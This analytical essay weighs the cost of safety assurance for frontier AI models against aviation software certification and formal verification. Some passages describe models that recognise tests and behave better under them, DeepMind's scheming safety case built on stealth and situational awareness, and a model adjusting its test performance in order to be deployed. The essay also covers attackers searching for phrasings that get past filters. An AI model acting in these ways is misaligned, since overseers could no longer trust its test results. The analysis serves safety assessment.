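In Gan's main case, moving compute from customers to safety research, and spending most of it early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which are no better supported than Jones's. The distinction between the two sources of compute is more useful than the percentages, because a company that funds safety by serving fewer customers could report the same safety share as one that funds it by slowing its research.

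### Pricing the evidence for a release

DO-178C lists what a software developer has to show for certification, and the cost is whatever it takes to show it, rather than a set percentage of the budget. An AI developer could budget the same way, by deciding what evidence it needs before releasing a model and then pricing the staff, compute and time to produce it.

The cost of a test programme depends mostly on how rare a failure the company wants to rule out. To be 95% confident that the chance of a model misbehaving in any one test is below *p*, testers need about 3/*p* tests in a row without misbehaviour. The same arithmetic applies to flight hours.

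According to Sacra, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that its Fable 5.1 model reads and $50 per million that it writes. At those prices, a test in which an agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $3. Anthropic would presumably pay less to run the same test.

| Misbehaviour in fewer than | Clean tests needed | Cost at $3 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tests | 3,000 | $9,000 |
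| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $900,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $90 million |

Even the last row might not be strict enough. Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, and one failure in 10 million decisions would still mean 100 failures a month.

Here is a hypothetical budget for one release, assuming each staff member costs $1 million a year. The staff numbers and most of the compute costs are guesses. The company wants to show that each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour happens in fewer than one test in a million.

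| Evidence | Person-years | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks | 60 | $50 million |
| Tests for 20 kinds of misbehaviour | 70 | $180 million |
| Attempts to break the safeguards | 40 | $10 million |
| Outside evaluators repeating the most important tests | 50 | $50 million |
| Writing and reviewing the safety case | 30 | Very little |
| **Total** | **250** | **$290 million** |

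Including $250 million for staff, checking the release would cost $540 million. A company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would also lose about $130 million if the work delayed the launch by two weeks and cut sales by 5% during that time. Checking three releases a year would cost $1.6 billion, excluding lost sales, or about 8% of Anthropic's estimated research and development costs at their 2026 rate. Ruling out misbehaviour at a rate of one in 10 million, instead of one in a million, would add $1.6 billion to the cost of each release.

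Other people would choose different inputs, but they could see which ones they disagreed with, which they can't do with a figure like "25% of compute". The budget also changes for sensible reasons, rising when a model gains a dangerous ability or goes to more users and falling when someone invents a cheaper test.

Acting on test results may cost more than running the tests. Sacra reports that customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy or commercial terms brought in an estimated 5–7% of its revenue, or $1.7–2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. The company would lose some of that revenue if it enforced its rules more strictly. Not all of those breaches involved safety.

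Bottom-up costing has two serious weaknesses. First, it covers only evidence that people know how to collect. Bengio and colleagues warn that current evaluations can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, and that advanced models may behave differently when someone is testing them. If so, the thirty-millionth clean test adds very little evidence. Second, a list of release tests leaves out research into better methods. That research needs its own budget, and a percentage may be the only practical way to set it.

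The developer also has an incentive to write a short list of objectives. In aviation, a committee wrote the objectives and a regulator decides whether the applicant has met them. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which governments would set the risk thresholds and employ experts to assess each company's safety case.

### Relabelling

A percentage target is easy to meet on paper. If a company spends 6% of a $16 billion research budget on safety, or about $1 billion, the one-third target requires another $4.3 billion. The company could cover much of that by counting as safety spending the work it already does to make models follow instructions, give accurate answers and pass quality tests.

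In reply, Dean and Larsen propose a strict definition that counts a computing job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that there are many borderline cases, but they don't think the exact definition matters as long as nobody can use "non-capabilities" compute to make large gains in capability. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs, and an independent auditor would check the result.

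This would make relabelling much harder, but some of the most useful safety work also makes models more capable, and a company under a strict cap would have less reason to do it. The overlap also matters in Gan's model, where promising a fixed safety share before knowing how well safety research works has little downside unless that research also advances capabilities.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that audited reports of compute are worth having whatever the target. A company could get around almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Regulators would therefore need the audits anyway, and checking the share of compute used for safety would add little to the cost.

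An audit of compute doesn't cover staff time. About 45% of Anthropic's costs in the first nine months of 2026 were for something other than compute and infrastructure, and a researcher's time is at least as easy to relabel as a computing job. A bottom-up list is harder to manipulate by relabeling, because an auditor can ask to see the test results instead of arguing about which budget paid for them.

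### How much money can safety work absorb?

At the 2026 rate, a third of Anthropic's research and development costs would be about $7 billion a year. Half of that would pay for about 3,500 safety staff at $1 million each. OpenAI's group working on the long-term risks of very advanced AI had about 30 people before members left in 2024. A company that tried to hire thousands in a year would probably hire many people with little experience, or outbid universities and outside evaluators for their staff.

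Bengio and colleagues would reply that few people have worked on many of these problems, so more research could well make progress. That is plausible for the first few doublings of the budget. But more money can't reliably produce breakthroughs, and Bengio and colleagues concede that some problems may need them and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time.

OpenAI's superalignment pledge is the one well-known test of a large commitment. The team never came close to using the promised 20% of the company's compute, but OpenAI had refused its requests for more chips, so nobody knows whether the team could have made good use of the full amount.

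Raising the share in steps would give companies time to train people. For example, ptd's 25% applies only once models reach a certain capability, and it rises after that. Gan's results are a reason to spend sooner, though, because safety research in that model does the most good early, when the field is smallest.

An AI developer could spend a larger safety budget more easily on compute than on salaries, because its researchers can run more tests on more versions of a model without hiring anyone. Compute taken from capabilities research can also go to customers, as about 70% of it does in Dean and Larsen's example. So a company that ran out of worthwhile safety projects could still slow its capabilities research, and would earn more from its existing models while it did so.

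## Where does the comparison between certified software and AI models fail?

Aircraft makers and frontier AI developers both decide when a product is safe enough to release. Both are tempted to check too little because extra checking delays sales, and a failure could harm many people who had no say in the decision. Most of the Level A staff in the 1999 survey expected their companies to cut back on MC/DC if the rules allowed it, and several leading AI developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

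A more general reason for the comparison is Rushby's account of certification, in which every kind of certification examines an argument that links evidence about a system to claims about its safety. DO-178C leaves the argument unstated because a committee worked it out in advance for a whole class of similar products. Rushby's account doesn't require a programmer to have written the system line by line, so it should apply to AI models too.

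The cost figures are harder to apply to AI than the principle is. They come from projects with a written specification, readable code, established methods and one known use. New versions were infrequent, and few people were trying to make the software fail. Most of this isn't true of frontier models, and some of the differences would raise the figures while others would lower them.

### No complete specification

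The spoiler software had a written rule for when to raise the panels, and testers could check every result against it. Nobody can write such a rule for what counts as a good answer to any question a user might ask. A developer can list things a model must never do, such as help someone make a nerve agent, and can describe its intended character in general terms. Much of what the model does will still be outside that list and too specific for the general description to settle.

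Self-driving cars have a smaller version of this problem. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers use machine learning to interpret camera images because nobody can state briefly what the right output is for each image. Without such a statement, engineers have nothing to verify the software against.

The best reply is that ordinary specifications have serious gaps too. Boeing's MCAS software met its requirements, and bad requirements caused nearly half of the in-service errors that respondents reported in the 1999 survey. A partial specification can also be good enough for a narrow job. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes how Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, reached an agreement with the FAA on a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins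 documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA accepted a method for showing that this kind of evidence meets the existing rules.

That case was unusually easy. The network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed a lot of computing, so engineers presumably had right answers to compare its outputs with. The network was also Level D, because the pilot could ignore a bad recommendation.

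For harder cases, the FAA wants applicants to set numerical requirements for the trained model and show that it meets them. These would cover how large the model's errors are likely to be, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all the inputs it should handle. An AI developer's evaluations are much closer to showing that a model meets such requirements than to checking code against a written rule.

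Most certification cost figures are too low for a frontier model because the model has no specification to verify against. In aviation, people outside the software team decide what the software should do, and published software costs leave out most of their work. An AI developer has to pay for that work itself. The share of spending that goes to verification would also be easy to misread, since a developer can only verify behaviour it has specified. A company with a two-page specification could verify all of it cheaply and still know little about its model.

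### Behaviour that nobody can trace to code

A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An engineer can print out every weight but can't say which requirement a given one serves. Engineers therefore can't build, for a neural network, the kind of links from requirement to code to test that let the spoiler team repeat only the affected tests after a change.

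Structural coverage exposed missing tests for the spoiler program, but it is much less informative for a neural network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage. A team could meet the requirement with that test and learn almost nothing about the network.

A Level A project's spending on MC/DC therefore has no sensible equivalent at an AI developer. Simply subtracting it from the benchmark would be a mistake, though, because the developer needs something else to serve the same purpose.

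EASA proposes "learning assurance" as a substitute, which means evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model works on data it hasn't seen. The applicant records where the data came from, how people labelled them and which training run produced each version of the model. An auditor can then trace a model back to its data, but still can't trace a decision to a particular weight. *Certified Control* instead proposes leaving the network unverified and verifying something simpler beside it.

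The Boeing 777 already did something similar with conventional software. Its main controller is complex, but a second one, based on the older 747, keeps the aircraft within limits that the simpler design can handle. For machine learning, EASA's 2024 concept paper suggests a monitor that switches the network off and hands over to a traditional backup. But EASA treats the monitor as a supplement to learning assurance. The monitor can make up for partly met learning-assurance objectives, but not for gaps in the safety assessment.

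A self-driving car needs a more sophisticated monitor, because the hard part is recognizing what is on the road. Suppose the monitor uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If it brakes whenever 10% of the pulses bounce off something close, snowfall will stop the car on an empty motorway, but if the threshold is 90%, it may let the car hit a motorcycle. A monitor that could tell snowflakes from motorcycles would itself be too complex to verify.

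In Jackson and colleagues' design, the main system does the difficult part, which is selecting lidar readings that together show a clear path. It must pass these readings to the monitor each time before driving on. The scanner signs its readings electronically, so the main system can choose among them but can't invent them. The monitor only has to check that the readings are genuine and close enough together to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. A small program can do this, and engineers can verify it thoroughly.

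If a separate checker can verify an AI model's answers and a regulator accepts this approach, the certification figures are too high an estimate of the cost of assuring the system, because only the checker needs expensive assurance. The approach works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as it is for some of the tasks AI models do, including many in programming and mathematics. But to check advice about a patient's symptoms, a doctor might have to repeat most of the diagnosis.

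### Methods that do not exist yet

DO-178C specifies what a company must do, and engineers know how to do it. Much alignment research still aims to find out what would count as evidence of safety. Aviation's experience with machine learning shows that this can take a long time.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C. The new standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their slides for a meeting with the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

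After seven years of work, the first edition will cover only part of the problem.

| | EASA guidance, 2024 | FAA | ED-324/ARP6983 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest criticality level | C | Case by case, starting at D | C |
| Training | Mainly supervised, finished before use | Finished before use | Supervised, finished before use |
| Left out for now | Levels A and B | Models that keep learning in service | Levels A and B, other kinds of learning |

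In supervised learning, engineers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer. Frontier developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. EUROCAE (2025) plans to add other techniques later, and its committee aims to publish a report on reinforcement learning in mid-2027.

The exclusion of Levels A and B matters most for the cost comparison. EASA's reasons for it are that there is little operating experience and that nobody has an accepted way to meet some of the objectives at the highest levels. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review that similarly found that mathematical proof, monitoring during use and limits on a system's design each meet only some of the certification objectives.

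Under the 2024 guidance, an aircraft maker couldn't get approval for a neural network in a Level A function, however much it spent. An AI developer that wants to borrow a cost figure has two unsatisfactory choices. The Level A figures include the cost of evidence that nobody knows how to produce for a neural network. Hilderman estimates that Level C software costs 55% more than good commercial software, but Level C isn't meant for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

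Certification methods were once new too, but regulators, research programmes and the employers of committee members paid to invent them, not the aircraft projects in the cost figures. A frontier developer pays for much of its own research into methods, so a benchmark taken from certified projects is too low by the cost of that research. That cost can't be estimated from the aviation figures.

There is no cost data from the machine-learning projects to fill the gap. Neither Collins nor the regulators appear to have published the cost of approving the altitude network. Bezzecchi and two colleagues say only that separate American and European processes would duplicate work and raise costs "dramatically", perhaps enough to keep machine learning out of aircraft. All three work for aerospace companies that would have to pay for both processes, but their concern is reasonable.

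The European rules are also still changing. In November 2025 EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI and planned a second proposal to apply them to particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards those narrower requirements. By then EASA (2026) had released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present. Concept papers aren't binding, so applicants can plan with them but can't be certain they describe the final rules.

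### A model with no single use

Engineers could assign the spoiler software to Level A because they knew the worst that could happen if it failed. An AI model might write a birthday poem, check a drug dose and help run a power station at the same time. If its developer grades it by the use where failure would do the most harm, writing the poem also requires Level A assurance, and the certification figure is too high for most of what the model does. Grading it by its typical use makes the figure far too low for the power station.

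Aviation avoids this problem by requiring a declared set of operating conditions. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest draft, reports that the agency does not think it can currently certify artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any task. The draft leaves room for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but strictly limits how safety-critical their uses can be.

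A good answer to the objection is to grade the use instead of the model. As Rushby explains, regulators certify aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. Similarly, a hospital that uses a model to check doses would need evidence for that use. The developer would supply information about the model, as component suppliers do. The hospital would pay for some of the evidence, so the developer would not bear the full cost of certification.

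Requiring approval for each use of a model wouldn't shift all of the safety testing away from the developer. Someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack won't apply for approval first. Only the developer can test for this kind of danger before release, and it has to test the model as a whole.

Choosing the wrong level would be a fairly small error compared with the other problems. The same program probably costs 1.5 to 3 times as much at Level A as at Level D, so the wrong choice would change the total by a factor of three at most. This assumes the levels are meaningful for a general-purpose model, which is doubtful.

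Certification also doesn't traditionally give credit for harm that a product prevents. A model that misses one dangerous drug interaction but catches fifty that doctors would have missed is safer than no model. According to the same blog post, EASA's draft would let an AI system drop one assurance level if it clearly makes operations safer overall, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. Estimates for the step from Level C to Level D imply that this drop would save roughly 25 to 40% of the software cost.

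### New versions every few months

EASA and the FAA want a model that stays fixed once it is in an aircraft. Even moving it to a different computer means working out which certification evidence is still valid. By contrast, OpenAI released a successor to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within two months.

A conventional software team can often show that a change doesn't affect most of the program. But further training adjusts weights that affect everything an AI model does, so a company that trains its model to write better code can't assume that the model's medical advice has stayed the same.

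Changing a self-driving car's software can invalidate years of safety evidence. Jackson and colleagues report that a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it kills people less often than human drivers do. Waymo had claimed 20 million miles when they wrote. Strictly, the count should restart each time the software changes.

At the hypothetical budget of $540 million per release, the evidence for three releases a year would cost about 8% of Anthropic's estimated research and development costs. If Anthropic released a model every month, the evidence would cost $6.5 billion a year, or about 30%.

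That estimate is too high, because a company can reuse its tests. If the first release of the year costs the full amount and each of the other eleven costs a quarter as much, the total is $2 billion, or about 10%. Reuse on that scale depends on automation and on how similar the versions are. Minor versions may share most of their training, while a new generation could need new tests for abilities that the last one lacked.

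Because AI developers release new models frequently, a certification percentage is too low if the developer treats it as a one-off cost, but roughly right if most of the evidence carries over from one release to the next. Aircraft software is little help in deciding which case applies, because its makers can spread the cost of certification over decades of service.

### Users who attack it

A flight computer has to cope with rain and worn sensors, but some users of an AI model deliberately look for its weaknesses. Airlines face deliberate attacks too, but airports pay for most of the defence, and the cost of certified software includes none of that spending.

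Attackers also undermine the usual way of describing reliability. Suppose that one phrasing in 10 million gets a dangerous answer past a model's filters. That would be an excellent rate if users chose their words at random, but an attacker whose program tries ten phrasings a second would find one that works in about 12 days on average, and sooner with some skill. Once the attacker publishes that phrasing, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it.

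Laboratories already test some software against attackers under the Common Criteria. In its concept paper, EASA also asks applicants to look for threats specific to machine learning, such as tampering with the training data, or inputs designed to take so long to process that the system stops responding. These requirements are sensible, but the few hundred thousand dollars a laboratory charges for a Common Criteria evaluation is a poor guide to the cost of defending a model that millions of people can query all day.

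An AI developer also has an advantage over an aircraft maker, because it runs the model on its own computers. It can watch for attacks, close accounts and change a filter within hours, while an airline might need months to update a fleet. This doesn't help if the developer has published the model's weights, since anyone can then run the model without the filters. Being able to respond quickly makes it sensible to spend more on monitoring after release. Most certification figures cover only development, so they leave out what could be the largest part of the cost.

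### Models that recognise a test

The software that controls an aircraft's spoilers runs the same instructions in a simulator as on a runway. But an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an unrealistic scenario, and behave better than it would in real use. Bengio and colleagues warn of this problem, which weakens the cost figures more than any other objection.

Conventional products have also behaved differently when tested. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. But engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could look for the instructions responsible. An AI model could learn the same behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no such instructions to find.

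Some simple arithmetic shows the effect on a test budget. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction *q* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1 − *q* provide any evidence about real use. To be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than a fraction *p* of real tasks, testers need about

3 / (*p* × (1 − *q*))

clean tests. For a rate of one in 10 million, at the earlier price of $3 per test, the bill grows quickly.

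| Share of tests the model recognises | Clean tests needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 million | $90 million |
| 90% | 300 million | $900 million |
| 99% | 3 billion | $9 billion |
| All | No number is enough | |

The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the tests the model fails to recognise are typical of real tasks. More importantly, testers don't know *q*. A model that recognised every test and a model that was perfectly safe would produce the same test results. If *q* might be close to 1, a cost figure based on the number of tests is meaningless, and spending more on the same tests won't help.

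Money can still buy other kinds of evidence. A developer can build tests from records of real tasks, which makes them harder for the model to recognise as tests, and can monitor the model in actual use. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. None of these methods gives complete evidence. Monitoring finds a failure only after it happens, and a method for reading a model's internal state must itself be verified. But they are better uses for the next $100 million than another 30 million clean tests.

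### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case suits an AI model better than a fixed list of objectives does, because its authors can choose evidence to fit the system. Rushby thinks a safety case can give stronger assurance than a standard at a lower cost, since the company skips work that adds nothing. But its authors may fool themselves, whereas a standard draws on the experience of a whole industry. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review judged the aircraft's safety case worthless.

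In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) notes that safety cases have become prominent in AI developers' policies. Feakins comes from the field of safety assurance and thinks AI researchers should use its methods more. The existing alignment examples Feakins draws on are theoretical "sketches", which show what an argument might look like but don't justify releasing a particular model.

One of the most developed examples, from Google DeepMind in 2025, concerns scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Google DeepMind argues that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm this way. One is stealth, the ability to get around monitoring unnoticed. The other is situational awareness, which means having enough information about itself and its surroundings, such as who is checking its work. If tests show that the model lacks either ability, it can't do severe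 harm by scheming, even if it tried.

This argument is practical because it depends only on testing what the model can do, not on knowing its aims, which nobody can measure well.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers critiqued the safety case. Two of them checked separate branches of its logic and then criticised each other's work. They found that the main claim, that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if misaligned, was broader than the evidence. The evidence concerned only scheming in one setting inside a company, and a misaligned model might do harm in other ways.

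The reviewers also objected that a model might need only one of the two abilities to do severe harm. A model with situational awareness but no stealth could, for instance, do such harm before anyone could stop it. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities.

This small change in wording greatly weakens the conclusion. Suppose testers are 95% sure that a model lacks stealth and, independently, 95% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If harm requires both abilities, the chance that the model has the abilities it needs is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If either is enough, the same test results give a chance of 9.75%, which is 39 times as high.

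A third objection was that the model's surroundings could supply what it lacks. Information might leak into its instructions, or a chain of agents might combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful sequence. The tests would then have underestimated the danger even though they measured the model's abilities accurately.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5, working on the code of a company called Robot-Corp. The paper acknowledges gaps in its argument. The model might adjust its performance on the stealth tests to be deployed. Also, the argument's threshold is based on how well human experts can evade oversight, and the experts tested may not have been representative.

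The case also includes a claimed rate of less than 1 in 40,000, with a note that the claim needs more justification. If the rate is per task, about 120,000 tests without a failure would support it, at a cost of $360,000. Google could easily afford this, but it is unclear whether the results would be evidence for the claimed rate if the model were trying to pass the tests.

Arguments from inability also go out of date. According to the same paper, any future version of the case will probably drop this part, presumably because newer models will have the abilities in question. A developer would then have to show that a capable model won't misuse its abilities or that other safeguards would stop it, and either is harder to show than a low test score.

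These safety cases can currently show that a particular model failed particular tests of ability, and they set out the reasoning clearly enough for outsiders to find mistakes. They can't support claims nearly as strong as those regulators accept for Level A software. They also don't help with budgeting yet, because no developer seems to have published what one cost. The spoiler team is finished when it has met 71 objectives. A team writing a frontier safety case has no such list, so the cost depends on how many objections the team or its reviewers insist on answering.

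## Will AI make verification cheaper, and how would that change the benchmark?

Most of the money in the certification figures paid engineers to write tests, review requirements and keep records. Nearly all the figures date from before AI could do much of that work. If AI makes the work cheaper, a budget based on those figures could be far too large. But AI is also making software cheaper to build, so verification could become a larger share of the total cost even as that total falls.

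The change is easiest to see in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets its specification. Engineers write the specification in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof that the code satisfies it. Four tests were enough to meet the strictest coverage requirement for the spoiler rule, while a proof would cover all eight combinations of its inputs. A proof can also cover every possible input to a real program, even when there are far too many to test.

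### What a proof cost before AI

The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls what memory and hardware other programs may use). In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian laboratory, finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code did what the specification required. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) breaks down the effort involved and estimates how much a second, similar kernel would take.

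| | seL4 | Similar kernel, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Building the kernel | 2.2 person-years | 2 person-years |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years | Reused |
| Specifications and proof | 11.5 person-years | 6 person-years |
| **Total** | **22.7 person-years** | **8 person-years** |
| Share spent on proof and tools | 90% | 75% |
| Cost per line | $362 | $127 |

People often summarise the project as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, a summary that *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) calls "quite incorrect". One problem is that nearly half of the 20 person-years went on tools that later projects could use, as the table shows.

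Klein and colleagues point out that eight person-years for a second kernel is only twice the four that a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary kernel of this size. That comparison is flattering, because the team built its own kernel in 2.2 person-years, and eight is about 3.6 times that.

The price per line depends heavily on what a researcher costs. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives $700 a line for 25 person-years of work, which implies about $240,000 per person-year. The $362 figure implies about $140,000. Both prices per line are below the $1,000 that the industry quotes for EAL6, the second-highest Common Criteria level. Klein admits this comparison isn't entirely fair, since an evaluation involves more than verification and is mostly about security.

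Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof of that code began in earnest, and the proof found another 144. Most were simple slips such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

Changes also took a lot of work to verify. A small improvement took a day to program and another two or three days to verify. Redesigning the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, took nine person-months of proof work. A team that released a new version every few weeks would have struggled to keep the proofs up to date.

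#### Tokeneer

Proof wasn't always the largest part of the budget. In the Tokeneer project, the US National Security Agency paid the British company Praxis to redevelop part of a system that controls entry to a secure room. Praxis wrote the main program in SPARK, a restricted programming language whose tools can prove that certain errors are absent. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) records how the team divided its 260 person-days.

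| Activity | Share of effort |
|---|---|
| Project management | 11% |
| Requirements | 10% |
| System specification | 12% |
| Design | 15% |
| Code and proof | 29% |
| System test | 4% |
| Supporting software and integration | 16% |
| Acceptance | 3% |

Requirements, specification and design took 37% of the effort, more than code and proof together. System testing took 4%, compared with about 25% on the company's other projects, partly because the 4% excludes work by an independent testing firm.

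The table doesn't separate proof from programming, but we can guess the split from the project's output. The team wrote 9,939 lines at 203 lines a day during coding, so coding would have taken 49 days, leaving about 26 for proof. Adding system test and acceptance brings verification to roughly 17% of the total, although some proof work also went into the specification and design.

Over the whole project, the team produced 38 lines of code a day, compared with 3 to 12 for Level A avionics. Tokeneer was a small demonstration that ran with simulated equipment, so the gap probably overstates the savings from proof. The program had few defects. Barnes and colleagues reported none since delivery, though a later page from AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, lists four.

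#### Airbus

For some of the A380's flight software, Airbus engineers wrote a mathematical contract for each small function and used a tool to prove that the code met it. These proofs replaced unit tests. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows such substitutions, though the team must still run some tests on the target computer.

Better performance can also offset the cost of proof. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CompCert compiler allowed Airbus to cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%. CompCert's developers had proved that it translates programs correctly, so engineers could let it rearrange their code without fear of changing what the code did.

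### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

AI is good at writing proofs and at many programming tasks because a computer can check the answers. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that if a model invents a false step, the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, in which Claude completed many difficult steps by itself but needed a human "project manager".

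In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a much larger project. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

The project started with fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. The researchers converted each test automatically into a mathematical statement that no input causes a failure, and Claude then had to prove it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs always exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, as long as

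- the input is smaller than 64 megabytes, and
- the program runs on a RISC-V processor and a Linux system that behave as the researchers' model of them does.

The size limit still leaves more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, so no amount of fuzz testing could have established the same result. The proofs also apply to the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

However, the theorems cover only RISC-V processors, which most laptops and phones don't have, and only the parts of each library that the test programs use. They also don't show that the libraries give correct answers. One of the 123, libexpat, reads XML files. A version that ignored every file and returned nothing would never crash, but it would be useless. The seL4 proof established much more about each line of code, so the two projects' costs aren't directly comparable.

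The project was still very large. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as Klein gives for seL4, though Claude may simply write longer proofs. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat. Anthropic sells Claude and so had a reason to publicise a success, but a proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

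#### Where the bugs went

A proved program can still fail in the parts nobody proved. One example is lean-zip, a library for compressed files with a proof in the language Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break it with Claude's help. In 105 million test runs, the library's own code produced no memory errors.

The attempt did turn up two bugs, both in code the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. The other, according to kirancodes.me, was in the unverified code that reads the list of files in an archive. A 156-byte file could give the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would crash trying to allocate that much memory.

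The specification can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get cheaper, most of the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove. In one example, a model had to translate a deliberately false step into formal language: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

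Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose formal statements passed the checker's basic tests 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study, leading models wrote specifications of existing software that were almost always grammatical but matched the actual code only about 46% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company that benefits when people pay for careful specifications, but the studies they cite support their view. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes the company's own method, which uses conventional tools to translate the code, existing libraries for the specification, and AI only for the proof.

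Boeing's MCAS had the same problem. A cheaper proof that the software met its requirements would have saved Boeing some money, but it would not have prevented the crashes, because the requirements themselves were flawed.

### Will regulators accept it?

There is little public evidence of AI doing certification work on aircraft, and no company seems to have reported getting DO-178C credit for an AI-written proof. Automation without modern AI has a longer record. In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) call certification the most expensive part of developing safety-critical software. With funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, they built tools that generate tests from written requirements and organise the results to match DO-178C's objectives. They tried the tools on the emergency functions of an open-source drone, which is very different from an airliner.

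Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, survey a verification tool that now works with language models and has been in use at the defence company Lockheed Martin. They still list compliance with safety standards as an open challenge. Cordeiro leads the tool's development, so they are unlikely to be too pessimistic about it.

The existing rules suggest that AI work will be easiest to approve when a person or a qualified tool checks it. The team must qualify any tool that replaces a required check, unless someone reviews its output, and it's hard to see how anyone could qualify a large language model. With formal proofs, the team could instead qualify the proof checker, which is a small program, and let any model write the proofs. People would still have to review the specification.

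AI-written tests are harder to approve, because a test can pass and still check the wrong thing. If one model writes both the code and the tests, the tests aren't independent, and both may contain the same misreading of a requirement. Even two different models may share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did. A company may therefore save a lot on writing tests but much less on the people who review them.

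### Cheaper verification can take a larger share

Suppose a project spends 50 units on building software and 50 on verifying it. If the cost of building falls by 90% and the cost of verification falls by half, the project spends 5 units on building and 25 on verification. Verification's share of the budget rises from 50% to 83%, even though it costs less than before.

| Building becomes cheaper by | Verification becomes cheaper by | Building | Verification | Verification share |
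|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 times | 2 times | 5 | 25 | 83% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 times | 10 times | 25 | 5 | 17% |

The total is 30 units in both the second and fourth rows, so the share doesn't measure how much the company saved. The share depends only on which activity's cost fell faster.

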